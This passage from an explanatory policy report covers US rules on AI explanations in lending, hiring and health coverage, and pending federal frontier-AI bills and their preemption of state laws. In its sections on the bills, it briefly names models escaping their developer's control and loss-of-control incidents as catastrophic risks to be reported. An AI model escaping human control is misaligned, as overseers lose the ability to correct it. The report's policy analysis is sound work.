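According to a footnote in the 2022 circular, explanations generated after the fact only approximate a model, and lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, which may be impossible with some models. A lender could test its stated reasons by changing the corresponding inputs one at a time and checking whether the model's score moves as expected. It could also use a simpler model, whose reasons it can read directly, if that model predicts defaults about as well.

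### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB proposed revising Regulation B in November 2025 (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2025) and finalized the revision on 22 April 2026. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The final rule took effect on 21 July.

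None of its three main changes concerns the notice of reasons. One narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and another restricts lending programmes that for-profit companies design for disadvantaged groups. The third removes the regulation's support for disparate-impact claims, in which a person challenges a neutral-looking practice because it hurts a protected group more than others.

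That third change makes the notice less useful for challenging discrimination. PYMNTS reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. Before the change, an applicant who learned that rent history had counted against them might have argued that it excluded far more Black applicants than white ones without good reason. Under the revised regulation, they would need evidence that the lender intended to discriminate, for instance by using rent history as a stand-in for race.

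The courts may not accept the bureau's reading that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) creates no disparate-impact liability. The National Consumer Law Center treats this reading as only the bureau's assertion in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether judges will agree. Mortgage applicants have another route because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.

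Bank examiners can still check whether lenders' reasons are accurate. The OCC, which regulates national banks, has been giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons. The framework can't override ECOA, but examiners have limited time and may pay little attention to what it leaves out.

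### Job applicants

No general federal law requires employers to tell rejected job applicants why they were rejected or that software screened them out. Employers must not discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, but an applicant who is told nothing about the decision will struggle to find out whether it was discriminatory.

People may learn why an algorithm rejected them only by luck, as in a case against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered this by submitting the same application with two different birth dates and getting an interview only with the more recent one. The company paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle. If it had been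 required to give the applicant accurate reasons, the first rejection letter would have had to mention age.

Other applicants have to guess why they were rejected. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday over more than 100 rejections, received one at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. The timing suggests that software made the decision, but doesn't reveal why. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed Mobley's age-discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40.

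#### Background reports and hiring scores

The main exception is again the FCRA. An employer that buys a background report on an applicant must first get the applicant's written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy of it and a summary of their rights, so they have a chance to point out, for example, that a criminal record belongs to someone else. After the rejection, the employer must send a notice much like the one a lender sends.

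The consumer bureau argued in Circular 2024-06 that these rules can also cover algorithmic scores that outside companies compile about workers. The bureau withdrew that circular along with the two on credit, but the argument relied on the statute's definition of a consumer report, which is still law. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which ranks candidates for employers, on a similar theory. If they are right, people could see and dispute scores they currently don't know exist. The theory wouldn't help against an employer that built its own tool and used only its own records, because there would be no outside report.

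#### The guidance removed in 2025

The EEOC published two guides on hiring software. The first, from 2022, explained how such tools could unlawfully screen out people with disabilities, for example by timing a test that someone completes with a screen reader. It suggested that employers tell applicants what a tool measures and how to ask for an alternative. The second, from 2023, explained how to check whether a tool selected one group at a much lower rate than another. The agency removed both guides from its website in January 2025.

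As with the credit circulars, the laws behind the guides remained in force. An employer must still make reasonable accommodations for a disabled applicant who asks. But an applicant who doesn't know that software will score their facial expressions has no reason to ask, so losing the advice on disclosure may leave some applicants without accommodations they need.

The ban on hiring practices with an unjustified disparate impact has a stronger legal basis than the equivalent ban in credit, because Congress wrote it explicitly into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give such cases low priority. Workers can still bring them, but they have to find the evidence themselves.

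### Medical software

Federal rules on transparency in medical AI are mostly meant to inform doctors and hospitals. A patient has no general federal right to learn that a program helped diagnose them, and the FDA's review of medical devices doesn't create one.

The most detailed rule covers the software that stores patients' records. The Department of Health and Human Services certifies this software. Certification is voluntary for software makers, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments, so a maker that stays out would lose most of its customers.

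Since 1 January 2025, certified software that comes with a predictive tool has had to show users up to 31 "source attributes". These include who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, uses to avoid, the data behind it, whether it takes race or other personal characteristics as inputs, and how well it performed in tests. The software's maker can mark some attributes as unavailable, including the results of testing at outside hospitals. The duty covers only tools that the maker supplies, so a hospital that adds its own may have to fill in the attributes itself.

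In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The alarm missed about two-thirds of the cases and performed much worse than its developer had reported. A doctor who could see that nobody outside the company had tested the alarm would have had reason to trust it less.

In December 2025 the department proposed to remove the source attributes as part of a broad cut to its certification rules. The people who choose a hospital's software have time to read the labels and more use for the information than doctors do, although supporters of the cut can point out that few doctors have time to look up 31 facts during an appointment. A hospital that relies on the labels should check whether the department has issued a final rule.

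Removing the source attributes would also make another duty harder to meet. Under a May 2024 rule against discrimination in health care, hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. For many tools, a hospital can find these inputs in the source attributes. Without them, it would have to ask each vendor and might not get a clear answer.

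The discrimination rule doesn't ban such inputs, since age is often medically relevant. Nor does it make a hospital tell patients what it found.

### Medicare Advantage

Patients have stronger rights when the decision is about payment. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the government pays to cover more than 30 million people, most of them over 65. When a plan refuses to cover a treatment, it must send a written notice that gives the specific reasons and explains how to appeal. Since January 2026, it must also give doctors a specific reason for refusing to approve care in advance.

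Besides explaining a refusal, a plan must base its decision on the patient's own condition and medical history. A doctor or another suitable health professional must review any refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. If the plan uses its own coverage criteria because Medicare's are incomplete, it must publish them and the evidence for them.

In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) explained how this applies to AI. If software predicts that a patient will need 17 days in a nursing home after a hip fracture, the plan may use the prediction to help with planning, but it can't stop paying on day 17 for that reason alone. It must first check the patient's condition and find that they no longer meet the criteria for nursing care. CMS also warned that software must not change the coverage criteria over time, as a model that keeps learning might do.

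Whether plans follow these rules is disputed. A lawsuit accuses UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, of cutting off nursing care based on a tool's predictions about patients' recovery, and alleges that about 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let the breach-of-contract claims go ahead.

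People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate among appeals is limited evidence of how often refusals are wrong overall. KFF, a health-policy research group, found that patients or doctors appealed about 12% of refusals of advance approval in 2023, and that plans reversed about 82% of those. These figures show that many refusals were wrong or at least poorly documented, but not how many of the 88% that went unappealed were. They also suggest that a notice with reasons and appeal rights does little for most patients who are refused, because they don't appeal.

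In November 2024, CMS proposed a further rule on AI that would have required health plans to ensure that automated systems provide fair access to care. It did not adopt the proposal in its final rule the following April. The older rules on individual circumstances, human review and written reasons still apply, and they cover AI even though they don't mention it.

### Who must say that AI was used?

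The credit letter in the worked example could meet every federal requirement without mentioning AI, a model or a computer, and so could a Medicare Advantage refusal. A company may usually stay silent about its use of AI, but it may not lie about it. An insurer that claimed a specialist had studied a case when only software had done so could face a deception claim.

A good explanation of a decision is generally more useful to the person affected than a notice that AI was involved. Someone who learns that a missed payment counted against them can check whether they missed it. Lenders have used automated scores for decades, so a sentence about software would appear in nearly every refusal letter, and applicants would soon learn very little from it.

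A notice that AI was used can do things that a statement of reasons can't. It can alert someone, such as a person refused a federal benefit, that software may have mistaken them for another person. It can also help lawyers and regulators notice that one tool is behind hundreds of separate complaints. Such a notice matters most in hiring, where applicants usually get no reasons.

Some states are going further than federal law. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose clearly that they used AI in decisions affecting customers (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Banks will also have to show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes.

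## What would Congress make mandatory, and what happens to state laws meanwhile?

As of early December 2026, Congress has not required developers to test frontier models or publish the results. Several bills would, and the most detailed ones would also stop states from enforcing much of their own law on testing and disclosure. Some of those state requirements are already in force, while the House texts would give developers at least a year after enactment to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors.

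### The state laws at stake

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their largest models. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that also requires independent audits. Federal law has no equivalent duties.

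### The June 2026 discussion draft

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They wanted comments before formally introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

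#### Who is covered

The draft uses the same computing threshold as Biden's 2023 order, 10^26 operations, but counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. To count as a "frontier developer", a developer must have started training a model above that threshold and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before, including affiliates' revenue. A developer with more than $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. Because the definitions depend on revenue, a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell would have no duties, however dangerous its model.

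The duties cover only catastrophic risk, so a biased hiring tool would not trigger them. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways: by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

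#### What they would publish

Within a year of enactment, each large developer would have to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. In the framework, the company must describe how it decides that a capability is dangerous, tests for that capability, and uses the results to decide whether to release a model. The framework must also cover the use of outside testers, the security of model weights, and risks from models that the company uses only internally.

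Every frontier developer, large or not, would also have to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. It would have to include the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement. Companies could remove trade secrets and security details if they explained what kind of information they removed and why.

The draft doesn't specify which tests a company must run or what result is good enough, although the Commerce Department could set methods and thresholds by regulation. If it didn't, a company could set its own danger threshold very high and stay below it.

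#### Independent verification

The draft relies on outside auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations, to guard against weak frameworks. CAISI would license these auditors after finding that they were independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. This would fill a gap in the September 2026 accord, which requires an outside auditor but sets no qualifications.

A large developer would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and undergo an audit every six months. The auditor could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. It would check whether the company was following its framework and, separately, whether the framework was good enough. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell CAISI.

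To be "good enough", the company must reduce risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose an auditor expects $1 billion in benefits from a model and sees a one in 1,000 chance that it will cause $200 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so the model passes. If the chance is one in 100, the expected damage is $2 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently estimate such chances to within a factor of ten, so two competent auditors could easily reach opposite verdicts. The test also lets benefits to a company's customers offset risks to everyone else.

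The audit reports would go to CAISI, and the public could not get them under the Freedom of Information Act. CAISI would publish only summaries of findings across companies.

#### CAISI's role and the penalties

CAISI exists today because the Commerce Department chose to create it. The draft would establish it by statute, authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and let it charge fees to auditors and large developers. It would license auditors, receive incident reports, and continue to evaluate American and foreign models. It could not block a release or make a company hand over a model for CAISI's own tests.

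Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. As in the accord, they would not have to tell the victim.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, so a company that published its framework 90 days late could owe up to $90 million. The US attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports. A company could be fined for hiding records from its auditor, but the draft sets no fine for ignoring the auditor's recommendations, so a company that released a model despite a damning report might not be fined.

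#### Which state laws it would suspend

Under the draft, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Development means everything before release, including the decision on whether a model is safe enough. The draft would probably suspend the rules in California, New York and Illinois on how companies test models before release, but probably not rules on reporting incidents with models already in use, because it protects state laws on activities at or after release.

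The draft also preserves generally applicable state laws and state laws on how people use AI, such as Colorado's rules on AI in lending. The Tech Times headline *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) is therefore too broad.

The timing is a more serious problem. The ban on state laws would begin at once, but companies would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, so Californians could lose the protection of the state's duty before the federal one replaced it. The federal duties would also expire three years after enactment, so they would fully apply for about two years.

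### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced the main parts of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from the longer text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is tougher in several places:

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest companies covered | $50 million in yearly revenue | No minimum, if the model is above the computing threshold |
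| Licensed auditor | Above $500 million in yearly revenue | Above $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Audit reports | Confidential | Published with redactions |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders |
| Ban on state laws | Three years | No end date |

Companies in the middle tier, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The Commerce Department would have to set minimum standards for those frameworks within 180 days, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with a weak one. A new under secretary for AI security would handle licensing instead of CAISI. The draft's whistleblower protection is gone.

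The biggest addition is an emergency power that would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The secretary would have to give written reasons, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

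The bill would also make this the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of such a risk. The sudden export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June showed that the clause addresses a real problem. Under the bill, Anthropic could have asked a judge to set aside a restriction imposed for that reason. Officials might still avoid the limit by citing a different reason, such as ordinary trade policy.

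The bill lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, which works against the bill's purpose. If more efficient training let developers build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could change the law to cover them.

The ban on state laws covers disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports, which are the core of the three state laws. The bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" but does not define "new", which leaves some doubt about existing duties. California could argue that SB 53 was already in force and so imposes nothing new. A court might well reject that argument, because the sponsors clearly want a uniform national rule. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and set terms for their own purchases.

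### What senators have proposed

Three Senate bills take different approaches to testing:

| Bill | What a developer must do | Who tests | Fine | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Nothing | A NIST centre, with voluntary cooperation | None | Sent to committee, February 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Take part in federal tests | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | Sent to committee, September 2025 |
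| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | Register the model and hand it over before release | National Security Agency (NSA) | At least $100,000 a day | Blocked on the Senate floor, September 2026 |

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) has two sponsors from each party. It defines red-teaming as "structured adversarial testing efforts of an artificial intelligence system". That is close to the definition in Biden's order, but a president could not remove it from a statute by revoking an order. The bill uses the term only to describe the work of a testing centre much like CAISI, so it would not require developers to red-team their systems.

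Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sponsored the second bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme that tests the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour. The two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in mid-September 2026, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). A separate Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would set up a similar evaluation programme and make participation mandatory.

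A bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would make the voluntary access in the June 2026 order mandatory. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before release. The bill's text (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by its ability to perform tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, not by the computing used to train it.

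Warner's AI safety bill, apparently this one, reached the Senate floor on 29 September, the same day the accord was signed. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that a Republican objection blocked it and that Warner promised to keep trying. Senators can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, but a single objection stops it, so the failure doesn't show how a majority would have voted. Earlier that month, the Senate also blocked a Republican bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

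Senators from both parties were also negotiating a broader bill. A draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### The executive order of December 2025

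While Congress debated, Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order. His December 2025 order on a national AI framework directed the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered "onerous" and gave several agencies ways to pressure states with such laws.

The Justice Department was to set up a litigation task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce, and did so in January 2026. In April the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI, and Colorado later amended the law.

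After Commerce published its list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. No such standard appears to be in force.

States with onerous AI laws were to lose access to whatever money remained from their share of a $42 billion broadband programme after they had paid to build networks. Agencies also had to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. It is unclear whether any state has lost money, but the threat may have discouraged some legislatures from passing AI laws.

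The order also led the Federal Trade Commission to propose a policy statement on "steering" by AI models. It called for recommendations to Congress, which the White House published in March 2026.

Democrats in both chambers responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would stop the order from taking effect. Brian Schatz of Hawaii sponsors the Senate bill, and Capitol Releases lists five cosponsors, all Democrats. The bill has little chance of becoming law while Trump can veto it.

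#### Why the order can't cancel a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law. An executive order can do the same only if it rests on power that the Constitution or Congress gave the president, and Congress has not given any president a general power to cancel state AI laws. California's SB 53 therefore stayed in force after Trump signed the order, and the state can still fine a company that breaks it.

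Each of the order's methods depends on someone else's authority. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law is invalid. The Supreme Court made it harder to challenge state laws on interstate-commerce grounds in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. The FCC can override state law only within the powers Congress gave it, which concern communications. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state internet rules in an area it had decided it lacked the power to regulate. An FCC standard for how developers test AI models would face a similar objection.

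The funding threat has limits too. Congress controls federal spending, and courts expect conditions on grants to states to be clear and related to the programme's purpose. Rural broadband has no obvious link to a state's rules on testing AI models. But a state would still have to sue to get its money, and some may prefer to weaken a bill instead.

### One national rule, state rules or no mandate yet

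The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argue that developers need one clear set of rules rather than a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A developer releases the same model in every state, and a catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border. Federal officials can also use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that state officials rarely see.

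The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier testing than for other uses of AI, because the three state laws are similar. A company could meet all their incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or sooner in an emergency. State rules on AI in hiring, lending and health care vary much more, but both House texts would leave most of those in place and remove state rules mainly in areas where the states already agree.

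Supporters of state action say Congress should set national rules, but states must be free to protect people until it does. The House draft's history supports them, because its $500 million revenue threshold, 15-day reporting deadline and requirement to publish a framework all closely follow California's SB 53. Congress has already learned from a state law, and a permanent ban on such laws would prevent states from trying further improvements. A reasonable compromise would make federal standards a minimum and let states go further, or delay the ban until the federal duties take effect.

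In a report carried by ArcaMax, Patrick Hedger of the technology industry group NetChoice objects to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and warns that data-sharing could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets. The licensed audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they would not cover small startups. But for the companies they do cover, twice-yearly access to unredacted records would create another way for secrets to leak.

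A better argument against mandates is that the science of testing is still young. Several of NIST's guides are drafts, small changes in set-up can shift a model's score, and no auditor yet holds the licence that both House texts require. This is a good reason to let an agency choose and update the tests, as the FRONTIER Act does, but a much weaker reason to leave out duties to publish results and report incidents, which don't depend on perfect tests.

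Other critics think the bills ask too little. One safety group said the June draft did not do enough to counter the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The lack of any power to stop a release supports that criticism, which the FRONTIER Act partly addresses.

### The prospects for a federal law

Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited Trump's continued opposition to regulation as one obstacle. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

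Democrats' gains in the November elections may change what a new bill contains. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could veto such a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Until a bill becomes law, frontier developers' clearest legal duties to publish and report on safety will come from the states.
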